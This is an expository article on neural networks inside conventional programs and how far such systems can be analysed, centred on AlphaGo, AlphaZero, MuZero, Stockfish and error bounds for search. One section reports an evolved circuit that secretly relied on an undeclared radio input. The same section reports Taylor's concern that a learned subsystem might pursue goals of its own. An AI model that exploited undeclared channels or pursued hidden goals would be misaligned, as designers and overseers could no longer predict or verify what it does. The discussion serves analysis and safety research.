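# Neural networks inside conventional software, and how far such systems can be analysed

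## Neural networks as parts of ordinary programs

Many AI systems are ordinary computer programs that call a neural network for one particular job. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through data. In a program that plays the board game Go, for example, people wrote the code that encodes the rules, lists the legal moves and searches through possible continuations, and they can explain every line of it. The program uses a neural network to estimate who is winning an unfinished game, and nobody wrote the rule the network applies. Its weights are a very long list of numbers that mean nothing to a person reading them.

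People understand the ordinary code in such a program but not the neural network. How much they can still know about the whole program depends on what the network does and how the surrounding code uses its output.

A *learned component* is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, here nearly always a neural network. A *conventional component* is a part that people wrote as explicit instructions. Components communicate through an *interface*, the inputs and outputs that the designers declared for them. In the Go program, the search passes a board position to the network and receives a number, and the two should exchange nothing else. A *specification* is an exact statement of what a component or a whole system must do. "Return a legal move within five seconds" is a specification, but "return a good move" is too vague to be one unless someone defines "good".

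Game researchers do have a definition, and it needs two more terms. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action in a situation a probability, and a policy network estimates a good one. The *value* of a situation is the result to expect from it under stated play. If z is the final result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and both players follow a policy π, then the value of a position s is

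v(s) = E[z | s, π],

the average result over all the ways in which the game could go on from s. A value network estimates this number. The words "under stated play" matter. A position can be a certain win between perfect players and a coin toss between beginners, so a network can be accurate about one of these values and badly wrong about the other.

*Analysability* is the extent to which people can derive true and useful statements about the whole system without knowing how its networks work inside. It comes in degrees. If the Go program's conventional code only chooses from the list of legal moves, people can conclude from that code alone that the program never plays an illegal move, even if the network returns random numbers. But they cannot conclude from the conventional code that the program beats strong human players.

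We can see every calculation in a neural network and still not understand what the results mean. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) writes a network as a chain of functions, f(x) = φ_K(φ_{K−1}(…φ_2(x))), with one function for each layer after the input. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before and adds a constant to each sum. In the common "ReLU" design, each hidden layer then replaces every negative result with zero. In the survey's example, the input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1, which become 1, 0 and 1. The next set of weights turns these into 3, −2 and 8, which become 3, 0 and 8. A person can do these calculations by hand, and a computer can do them just as exactly for millions of weights. But following the arithmetic gives us no reason to believe that a network's output is, for example,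 the chance of winning a game of Go.

### Five jobs for a network

The first job is estimating a quantity, and the value network is the standard example. The surrounding code computes with the estimate, so any error enters the computation. An error may decide the game, but a small one won't change the choice of move if one move is far better than the others.

In other programs the network proposes answers, and a *checker*, which is conventional code, tests each answer exactly and rejects wrong ones. For example, a language model can suggest the next step of a formal mathematical proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a theorem prover, has solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If the network in such a system is terrible, the system wastes time and finds nothing, but a sound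 checker still won't accept a false theorem.

A network can also guide an algorithm that is correct regardless of the network's output. For example, binary search finds a name in a sorted list of a billion names in about thirty steps, halving the range at each step. If a network guesses the name's position, the program can start there and widen the range until it finds the name. This takes fewer steps than binary search if the guess is good and more if it is bad. Unlike a prover, which may never produce a proof if its network is bad, the program always finds the right answer eventually.

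Perception is harder to check. In a self-driving car, a network may turn a camera image into a list of objects with their positions, and conventional code then plans a path around them. No checker can compare the list with the actual street, because the program has access to the street only through its sensors. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, even correct planning code will plan a path as if the pedestrian were not there. The network also can't be tested against an exact specification, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

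Last, a network can control a machine directly. It might read a drone's tilt and speed many times a second and set the thrust of each motor. Each output affects the next input, so errors can build on each other. But engineers have good equations for how a drone moves, and they can state requirements exactly, such as "the tilt never exceeds thirty degrees".

The boundaries between these jobs are not sharp. A policy network in a Go program proposes candidate moves, much as the language model proposes proof steps, but there is no quick, exact test of whether a Go move is good, so the program can only search further.

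### Backgammon, and Kautz's classes

Ordinary programs contained neural networks before the current wave of AI. In 1989 Neurogammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, won the first Computer Olympiad in London. It contained seven small networks. One handled the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes, and the other six chose moves at different stages of the game. Tesauro trained them on 400 games he had played against himself, treating his move in each position as the correct one. The program played at the level of an intermediate human player.

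His next program, TD-Gammon (1992), played at the level of a world-class tournament player. It kept the input features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon but dropped the human examples. "TD" stands for temporal difference, a training method that compares successive estimates. If the network rates a position at 0.6 and the position one move later at 0.7, training raises the first estimate a little. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the later estimate. For each dice roll, ordinary code lists the legal moves, the network scores the position after each one, and the program plays the move with the best score.

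*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) placed TD-Gammon in a line of game research that goes back to Claude Shannon's proposal for a chess program and Arthur Samuel's program that learned checkers. Other researchers replicated the backgammon result, but similar training had only limited success elsewhere in those years. Why it had worked so well in backgammon remained open to dispute, though the uncertainty concerned only the learned part of the program and not its conventional code.

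People now often call such programs neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as logic, explicit rules and search. Belle and Marcus, who argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that scaling up networks is not enough, call the field a "broad church". The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted it into classes in a 2020 award lecture, and *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) restates them. In one class, the input and output are symbols and a network does all the processing in between, as in a language model. In another, which Kautz writes as Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic problem solver uses a network as a subroutine for pattern recognition. His examples are self-driving cars and the Go program AlphaGo with its successor AlphaZero. In a third, a network turns raw perceptual input into symbols and a separate reasoner works on them. In the remaining classes,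 which mix the two more closely, symbolic programs generate training data for a network, symbolic rules determine its structure, or symbolic reasoning is embedded inside it. The 2021 paper counts five classes in the lecture, but current lists have six because they split one of the five in two.

### The argument for analysability

The case for being able to understand such programs without opening their networks has four premises.

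1. The algorithm premise: the conventional code does what its designers claim, if its components return correct answers.
2. The function premise: the network computes, nearly enough, the function it is named for, on the inputs that occur.
3. The error premise: the network's errors change the system's behaviour by a bounded amount.
4. The interface premise: the network affects the rest of the program only through the declared interface, and does only the job assigned to it.

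If all four assumptions hold, people can know a great deal about the whole system without understanding how the network works inside. None of the assumptions is absurd, and all four are probably true for some systems, but none can be taken for granted.

The premise about the algorithm is the easiest to defend because people wrote the algorithm and its code. For example, if a chess program looks several moves ahead and has a correct value for every position at the end of its search, it can work backwards to a correct value for the starting position. It gives each position the highest value among the positions that can follow when it is the program's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's. The proof doesn't depend on where the values at the end of the search came from, but it applies to the program only if the code matches the algorithm, and programmers can make mistakes when writing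 it.

Problems usually start with the function premise. An output labelled "probability of winning" is not necessarily that probability. Training makes the output match results in the training data, and how well it matches results elsewhere is an empirical question. The phrase "on the inputs that occur" raises another difficulty, because the program partly determines which inputs occur. A search that prefers highly rated positions will steer towards good positions, but also towards positions that the network overrates.

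Whether small errors in a network's estimates have only small effects depends on the conventional code that uses them. This helps analysis, because people can read that code. Suppose every estimate lies within 0.05 of the true value and the program picks the move with the highest estimate. The chosen move is then at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because the network can underrate the best move by at most 0.05 and overrate the chosen one by at most 0.05. But suppose a car brakes if the network estimates that an obstacle is closer than ten metres. If the obstacle is 9.9 metres away and the network estimates 10.1, the car doesn't brake.

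The first half of the interface premise is that nothing leaks around the interface. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on AI safety, describes such a leak. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, avoiding the capacitors a human designer would have used. The circuit produced the output the researchers had asked for, but it depended on an input that nobody had declared. Soares points out that tests on a simulated board would not have exposed the problem if the simulation left out radio.

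The other half is that the network does only its assigned job. In a write-up of the motives behind MIRI's research, which appears in MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Jessica Taylor distinguished top-level reasoning, which designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which the designed process produces and designers do not understand by default. In AlphaGo, the top level includes the search and the training procedure, while the subsystem reasoning is whatever happens in the policy network, which may include predicting a move's consequences. Taylor thought that the top level explained most of AlphaGo's performance. She contrasted it with a program that breeds game-playing policies by combining the ones that score well. The top level of that program is just selection, and anything clever happens inside the policies, so fully understanding the selection code would reveal little about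 how the winner plays. Taylor was concerned that a powerful enough subsystem might pursue goals of its own.

That concern applies much less to a network that returns one number per board position than to one that writes programs and runs them. A narrow interface limits the damage a bad network can do, because a wrong number can lead the search to a bad move but can't delete a file.

### Knowing how in principle

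Soares used the history of chess to argue that an idealised algorithm is useful even if the real system only approximates it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe claimed in an essay that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess necessarily follows from another. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine could not play chess. In 1950 Shannon published a paper explaining how a computer could play perfect chess with enough computing power. By Soares's count, it took another forty-six years to get from there to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the human world champion. Deep Blue never computed the full tree of possible games, but its builders knew about game trees and how to search back through them, and someone with only Poe's knowledge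 would not have been ready to start building it.

Soares drew a test from this. If programmers can't say how they would solve a problem with a computer the size of Jupiter, they probably lack some basic concept, and they are not ready to build the practical version. His example of a problem that fails is building a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. When a task has a well-defined score, a brute-force program can treat its hypotheses about the world as black boxes. It runs each one, reads off the predicted score, and chooses the actions that score best. The diamond task has no such score, so the program would have to look inside its model of the world and find the carbon atoms.

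An unexplained neural network is tolerable in a program when it outputs exactly the quantity that the rest of the program needs, as a value network does, but much less tolerable when the quantity that matters is somewhere inside the network.

Jacob Cannell disagreed in the comments. He thought the essay reflected an older kind of computer science, attached to exact solutions, and argued that modern machine learning is more like computer graphics. In his account, graphics systems combine a few simple principles with many special-case approximations, and people judge new techniques by trying them and measuring the results, without proving that they beat the old ones. He thought safety would have to work the same way, with developers building small, limited systems first, watching how they behave as they grow, and propagating the safest designs. He allowed that theory would be useful if it could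 lead practice, since there might be little time for experiments.

Soares replied that he had never expected exact solutions. He argued that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s, programs that reasoned from curated facts with many ad hoc rules, could also have said that their subject was too messy for theory. Then Judea Pearl and others developed the theory of probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell recalled instead that graphical models took over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that expert systems, including most Go programs, stayed in use elsewhere for decades until neural networks replaced them.

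Within a year AlphaGo had beaten one of the best players in the world, but this didn't settle the argument in favour of either man. Its search descends from the game trees that Soares was praising, but it learned to judge positions through training, and the evidence that its judgement was good came from playing games, as Cannell would have expected. The radio circuit is a more serious problem for Cannell, because experiments test only the conditions that the experimenters thought to include. The problem for Soares is that understanding an ideal reveals little about a particular approximation until somebody has measured or bounded the gap between them. MIRI's programme of "highly reliable agent designs" grew out of this way of thinking. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) count it among the most controversial and ambitious approaches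 to AI safety.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Mathematical proof suits the algorithm premise best. A theorem about a search procedure, or a machine-checked proof about the code, covers every input. Theorems also bear on the error premise by showing how far an error of a given size can propagate, but they generally can't establish how large the network's errors are.

That requires examining the network's inputs and outputs. Huang and colleagues separate verification, which comes with a provable guarantee, from testing, which runs the network on many cases and looks for failures. The strongest guarantee either establishes that a property holds or gives a counterexample. Weaker ones bound the answer from one side, or from both sides with bounds that tighten as the computation runs, and the weakest attaches a statistical error tolerance to the claim. Verification can be NP-hard even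 for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. It also needs a property to verify. A typical one is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input leave the network's answer the same, but that answer can still be wrong.

Statistical learning theory offers another kind of guarantee, called "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the learned function errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. One commenter in the same thread thought such bounds "quite doable" for learning systems in general, and another called that an open research problem. Even where a bound exists, it is too weak to establish the function premise. The fraction ε of inputs with errors may include every case that matters, and the assumption that new inputs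 come from the same source fails under *distribution shift*, when the inputs in use differ from those in training.

Experiments test the error premise differently from theorems. In an *ablation*, researchers remove or disable one component and measure the change, which shows how much the whole system depends on it. In an attack, they search for inputs on which the network fails and check whether the rest of the program recovers. A successful attack refutes a claim that the system is safe on all inputs, but a failed one is only weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might still succeed.

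The interface premise is the hardest to test from outside. Engineers can prevent leaks by isolating a network so that it has no undeclared inputs. But whether the network does only its assigned job depends partly on what it computes, so studies of network internals provide the most direct evidence. Systems in use test all four premises together, under real conditions that no laboratory fully reproduces. However, when such a system fails, its record may not show which premise was false, and a good record is evidence only for the conditions in which the system has operated.

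## How AlphaGo and its successors use value and policy networks

Go has too many possible games to search completely. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. AlphaGo, introduced in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), reduces the search in two ways. A value network estimates the outcome from a given position, so the program can stop looking ahead after some moves instead of searching to the end of the game. A policy network directs the search to likely moves, so the program can ignore most of the legal ones.

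*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the division of a game program into a search function and an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The paper combined this division with minimax, the method of working backwards through the game tree with each side choosing its best move. For decades, game researchers assumed that a search should try every move, because a harmless-looking move can lead to a deep attack. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), introduced in 2006, instead builds the tree one continuation at a time, spends more effort on continuations that look promising, and leaves many moves unexplored. Early versions had no good evaluation function for Go, so they used *rollouts*, playing quick, partly random moves to the end of the game many times and averaging the results. This brought Go programs to strong amateur level, where they stayed for years.

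### One simulation, step by step

The root of the search tree is the current position. For each move a from a position s, the program stores three numbers. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move. Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search reached after trying it. P(s,a), the prior, is the probability the policy network assigned to the move before any search.

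A *simulation* is one pass down the tree and back. It starts with selection. From the root, the program repeatedly chooses the action that maximises

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where N(s) is the total number of visits to the moves from s and c is a constant. It continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Expansion adds that position and stores a prior for each legal move from it. Evaluation asks the value network for the likely result, or uses the real result if the game is over. Backing up then returns along the path, adds one to each N and averages the new evaluation into each Q. The sign changes at every step, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

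Only P and the estimates inside Q come from training. N is a plain count, ordinary code does the averaging, and the programmers choose c. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice gradually comes to depend more on Q. A low prior delays a move but doesn't forbid it, because √N(s) keeps rising while the program examines other moves. However, the search can easily end before the program tries the delayed move.

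Suppose c is 1 and a position has three moves with 16 visits between them, so √N(s) is 4.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 4/11 ≈ 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.24 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 × 4/3 ≈ 0.13 | 0.13 |

The program searches move B. If the value network rates the new position at 0.5 for the player choosing the move, B's average becomes (4 × 0.30 + 0.5)/5 = 0.34, and its visit count becomes 5. The next simulation will choose B again, with a score of about 0.55. If instead the opponent has a strong reply in the new position and the network rates that position at −0.9, B's average falls to 0.06 and its score to about 0.27, so the next simulation chooses A.

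This is how search corrects the network's initial assessment of a move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), which describes a recent chess program of this type, gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network may favour the move at first, but if the search finds a dangerous reply, the move's average value drops and later visits go to a safer move.

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. In the table, that move is still A, although B has the higher average. Four evaluations are weak evidence, and if B is better, further simulations will give it the most visits.

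AlphaGo's actual code is more complicated than the four-step search. AlphaGo ran 40 search threads at once, and each thread temporarily recorded imaginary losses along its path, then removed them afterwards, so that the threads would not all follow the same path. It also added a position to the tree only after the number of visits to the move leading there had passed a threshold. People can read and check this code, but a proof about the four-step search would have to be extended to cover these details before it applied to AlphaGo.

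### AlphaGo's separate networks

The original AlphaGo had four learned components, and DeepMind trained them in stages.

Silver and colleagues trained the supervised policy network on 30 million positions from human games on KGS, an online Go server. Training raised the probability that the network gave to the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. But it took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, which is too slow for playing thousands of games to the end. So they also trained a rollout policy, a much simpler model that adds up weights for small patterns of stones. It predicted 24.2% of the human moves but took 2 microseconds to choose a move.

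The reinforcement-learned policy network started as a copy of the supervised one and then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This gave it varied opponents, so it didn't just learn to beat its current self. After a win, training made all of its moves in that game a little more likely, and after a loss it made them less likely. This method is crude, since a blunder in a won game also becomes more likely, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins than in losses.

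The researchers trained the value network last. Their first attempt, using whole human games, failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but have the same final result, so the network memorised the results. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between estimate and result, was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the policy network trained by reinforcement learning play 30 million games against itself, and they trained the value network on a single position from each. With this data, the errors were 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

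AlphaGo evaluated each new position in two ways and mixed the answers,

V(s) = (1 − λ) · v(s) + λ · z,

where v(s) is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout, and λ was 0.5 in the main version. A single call to the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the reinforcement-learned policy, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo took its priors from the supervised network, although the reinforcement-learned network played better on its own. Silver and colleagues found that the supervised network worked better inside the search, presumably because humans choose from a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. A prior only has to put the good moves among those the search examines. How well a network plays by itself is therefore not a reliable guide to how well it works inside the program.

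This version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including its search.

### One network, with the search as its teacher

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games and no rollouts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the separate networks with one that has two outputs,

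(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p is a list of move probabilities, v is the estimated result, and θ stands for the weights. The weights started out random, and all the training data came from the program's games against itself.

In each position of a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations. It converted the visit counts into search probabilities π, so a move with half the visits received a probability of one half. It chose each of the first 30 moves at random according to π, to add variety, and after that it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that it would sometimes try moves to which the network had given low probabilities. When the game ended, ordinary code calculated the result z from the rules, and the program stored every position with its π and z.

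Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + k‖θ‖².

The last term, with a small constant k, discourages large weights and so limits memorisation.

The first term trains the value. Suppose the player to move wins 70% of the games that pass through a certain kind of position. An output of 1 matches the result in most of these games, but its average squared error is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. An output of 0.4, which is the average result (0.7 − 0.3), has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.84, the lowest possible. Minimising squared error therefore trains the network to estimate the expected result, at least if the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

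The middle term trains the policy. Suppose the search begins with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for moves A, B and C, and ends with 25%, 70% and 5% of the visits. The term is then about 1.09. If the network had given priors of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, the term would have been about 0.75, the lowest possible value for those visits. So training moves the priors towards the visit shares.

The network therefore learns from the search. The search starts from the network's guess, looks ahead, and usually finds a better move. Training adjusts the network to match that move, so the next search starts from a better guess and wastes fewer simulations on bad moves. The cycle then repeats, with each new guess already reflecting part of the lookahead that once took 1,600 simulations.

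Real game results keep entering the training through z, so it isn't circular. But the loss function doesn't guarantee that each round improves the program. If v is badly wrong, the search may choose a worse move than the prior would, and training will copy that too. A safeguard in AlphaGo Zero's ordinary code let a new network generate training games only if it had won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped the test and kept updating one network.

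Merging the networks made move predictions slightly less accurate and estimates of results more accurate. Silver and colleagues thought that serving both purposes pushed the network towards a more general internal representation of the board. Sharing layers might also make the two outputs fail together. The selection formula adds a bonus based on the prior to the average value, so if the shared layers represent a position wrongly, both terms could be too high for the same bad move.

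*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess games can be drawn. In training, it ran 800 simulations per move. Its search code used almost the same settings for all three games, but each game had its own trained network.

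The basic method is still in use. Braun trained a chess network with 6.32 million weights from scratch in two and a half days, on one machine with eight graphics processors. His network outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the search uses the win probability minus the loss probability. The search therefore gives the same value to a nearly certain draw and a wild position with equal chances for both sides, although the network's output distinguishes them.

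### MuZero also learns the lookahead

AlphaZero's search tree contains real positions, because code containing the game's rules computes the exact position that follows each move the search tries. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019) replaced that code with a network in MuZero, because many problems outside board games have no exact simulator.

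MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns the next hidden state and an immediate reward. The prediction function turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value. To look three moves ahead without constructing a board, the program applies the representation function once and the dynamics function three times.

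Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, feeds the actions that really followed into the dynamics function for five steps, and compares the outputs at each step with what happened. The loss becomes

l = Σ_k [ l_r(u_k, r_k) + l_v(z_k, v_k) + l_p(π_k, p_k) ] + c‖θ‖²,

where k runs from 0 to 5. The three parts inside the brackets compare predicted with observed reward, predicted value with the result, and predicted move probabilities with the search's visit shares. Nothing in the loss requires a hidden state to match a real board or even to contain enough information to redraw one, so what it does represent is a separate empirical question.

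MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in the board games, but much less of its search can be inspected. AlphaZero's rules code removes illegal moves throughout the tree and stops the search at the end of a game. MuZero removes illegal moves only at the root, where the real game supplies the list of legal moves. Further down, nothing prevents the search from trying impossible moves or continuing past checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns to give very low probability to moves that never occur in its training games, and they train it to keep predicting the same value after a game has ended. This works well in practice, but it replaces a coded rule with learned behaviour. People can still prove from the code that MuZero will not play an illegal move in a board game, but not that the continuations it considered were legal.

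### What people still write

| Program | Set by training | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Priors, values, rollout policy | Rules, board features for the networks, tree bookkeeping, selection formula, mixing of values and rollouts, time limit |
| AlphaGo Zero | Priors and values, in one network | Rules and scoring, use of board symmetries, tree bookkeeping, selection formula, simulation limit, resignation rule |
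| AlphaZero | Priors and values, in one network | Rules and scoring, tree bookkeeping, selection formula, simulation or time limit |
| MuZero | Priors, values, rewards, and the effects of moves inside the search | Legal moves at the root, tree bookkeeping, selection formula, simulation limit |

The game MuZero is playing still contains the rules as code and reports the legal moves and the final result, but MuZero's search can't use those rules to look ahead. MuZero's selection formula also differs slightly from the one above, because c grows slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

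The rule for stopping a game can depend on the network even though people wrote the rule. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned training games when its estimated value fell too low. The researchers wanted fewer than 5% of those resignations to be in games the program could still have won, so they turned resignation off in 10% of games, played them to the end, and used the results to set the threshold. Ordinary code could therefore measure how often the value estimate was wrong and limit the harm without anyone having to know why it was wrong.

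### Stockfish puts a network into a different search

Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, uses a learned component of the same kind inside a quite different algorithm. That algorithm is *alpha-beta search*, which computes the same answer as minimax but skips branches that can't affect it. If one move guarantees the program a score of 0.3, and another allows a reply that holds it to 0.1, the program can safely skip the remaining replies to the second move because that move is already worse. Stockfish also uses many other shortcuts based on chess knowledge, which are not always safe.

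Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played in 2017, had no neural network. It scored a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, using weights tuned partly by hand and partly automatically. It examined 70 million positions per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, and lost the 100-game match without winning a game. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that scores positions, following a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs. The network runs fast enough for alpha-beta search because a move changes only a few pieces, so the program can update most of the first layer's sums without recalculating them. The network does not propose moves, and conventional code still determines what to search.

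Errors in the network's ratings affect minimax searches, such as alpha-beta, differently from MCTS. Suppose ten positions all have a true value of 0, and the network rates nine of them correctly and one at 0.8. If the program can choose freely among them, minimax returns the maximum, 0.8, while an average over all ten gives 0.08. Silver and colleagues suggested this as a reason why MCTS suits neural networks, whose errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions. Errors can cancel if they point in different directions, but averaging does not remove a mistake that the network makes in all ten. MCTS also gives more weight to highly rated positions, because it visits them more often. Stockfish's later success with a network shows that alpha-beta can work with learned evaluations too, if the network is fast and accurate enough.

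### What the names promise

In AlphaGo, a move's prior is closer to the chance that a strong human on KGS would play it than to the chance that it is the best move. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the prior instead predicts the share of visits that the search will give the move.

"Value" is more troublesome, because the word already has an exact meaning in game theory. The game-theoretic value v*(s) is the result under perfect play by both sides. At the end of the game it is the actual result, and before that

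v*(s) = max over a of −v*(s_a),

where s_a is the position after move a, seen from the opponent's side. In Go as AlphaGo played it, where every game ends in a win or a loss, v* is always +1 or −1. If a value network returns 0.4, that cannot be the game-theoretic value of the position.

Silver and colleagues wrote that they would ideally like to know v*, the value under perfect play, but that in practice they estimated the value under their strongest policy and used it as an approximation. The network's estimates can differ from the results of the system's own games, and those results can differ from the results of perfect play. Researchers can measure the first difference by testing the network on new games, as they did for AlphaGo. They cannot measure the second in an ordinary Go position, because nobody knows the perfect result. In chess, they can measure it for positions with up to seven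 pieces, for which exhaustive tables give the exact result.

The kind of play that the value estimate refers to also changes from version to version. In the 2015 AlphaGo, a policy network played without search, so the estimate described a weaker player than the program that used it. In AlphaGo Zero, the estimate referred to play with search, using 1,600 simulations per move, added noise, some randomly drawn moves, and a mixture of recent networks. Braun also softens the targets for positions far from the end of a game, blends in some of the search's own estimate, and uses such an estimate in place of the result when a game runs too long. His network's output is useful for search, but it isn't exactly the expected result under any player's play.

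The difference matters most where the system plays badly. If a position can be won only through a sequence of thirty exact moves that the program never finds, the program loses from it every time in training, and the network learns a value near −1. That value correctly predicts the program's own results, even though the position's true value is +1. A similar problem arises if the program misjudges a certain shape of stones. It plays both sides in training, so its opponent misjudges the shape too and may never exploit the mistake. The training results then match the network's predictions, and its measured error stays low until the program meets an opponent who plays differently.

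## Theorems about search with imperfect value and policy estimates

A game program's search treats the value network's estimates as correct, although they contain errors. If people know how large the errors are, they can prove limits on how much worse the program will play because of them, and they can also prove what some searches would do if they ran for long enough. However, most of these proofs cover a simpler search than the one in AlphaZero or Stockfish, and the limits are often too loose to be useful.

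### How an error travels up the tree

Suppose a program examines every line of play to a fixed depth, uses the network to rate the position at the end of each line (a *leaf* of the tree), and works backwards by minimax. Let v* be the value of a position under perfect play, and let ε be the network's *worst-case error*, the largest gap between its estimate and v* over all the positions considered.

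If the estimate for each leaf is within ε of its true value, the search gets the value of the starting position wrong by at most ε. When the program is to move one level above the leaves, the position's true value, x, is the highest true value among the leaves below it. The best leaf has an estimate of at least x − ε, so the highest estimate is at least x − ε. No leaf has a true value above x, so no estimate is above x + ε. The same reasoning applies to the lowest value when the opponent is to move. Repeating the argument at each level up the tree shows that the error is at most ε, however deep the tree is.

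Each move the program chooses then loses at most 2ε, as in the first section's example, where errors of 0.05 could lead to a loss of 0.1. The opponent's replies add nothing to the loss, because v* is already the value against the best possible reply. A program that makes T moves therefore loses at most 2εT in total.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the program makes 75 moves, half the moves in a typical game of Go. The limit is then 7.5. But the largest possible loss is 2, from turning a won game (+1) into a lost one (−1). The limit reaches 2 after twenty moves, so it provides no information from then on.

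In this example the limit is also far too pessimistic. In Go v* is always +1 or −1, so a move loses either 0 or 2. If ε is below 1, a move loses less than 2, and therefore nothing. A program would play perfectly with ε = 0.05 or even ε = 0.9. In chess, where a draw is worth 0, ε would have to be below 0.5 to guarantee perfect play.

However, ε < 1 requires the network to predict the right winner in every position the search considers. If it rates a single won position at −0.1, ε is at least 1.1, and the limit for one move is at least 2.2.

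Researchers usually measure average errors on a sample of positions, as they did for AlphaGo's value network, but a low average error doesn't guarantee a low worst-case error. A network that is exactly right in 999 positions out of 1,000 and wrong by 2 in the last has an average squared error of 0.004 and a worst-case error of 2.

A large error can also be harmless. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, point out that adding a constant to a perfect value function makes it look inaccurate but doesn't change the moves it leads to. If a network overrates every leaf by 0.3, and all the leaves are at the same depth, the theorem allows a loss of 0.6 per move, but the actual loss is zero. Errors do damage when they differ between competing moves, and ε doesn't measure those differences. Boige and colleagues therefore measure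 the error in the values separately from the *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen move is than the best one, in solved games such as Connect Four.

### When later rewards count for less

Many tasks outside board games have no fixed end, so researchers use a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now.

Suppose a program looks one step ahead, adds the immediate reward to γ times the estimated value of the next situation, and takes the best action. Each choice costs at most 2γε, because the estimates count only γ times. Later losses count less in turn, so the total is at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals

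2γε/(1 − γ).

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning for control tasks, lists this among its standard results. To extend it to a lookahead of ℓ steps, one more fact is needed, which Winnicki and Srikant (2023) state in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*: each exact step of lookahead multiplies the worst-case error by at most γ. After ℓ − 1 steps, the error is at most γ^(ℓ−1)ε. The program then chooses as if it were looking one step ahead with these better values, and so loses at most

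2γ^ℓ·ε/(1 − γ).

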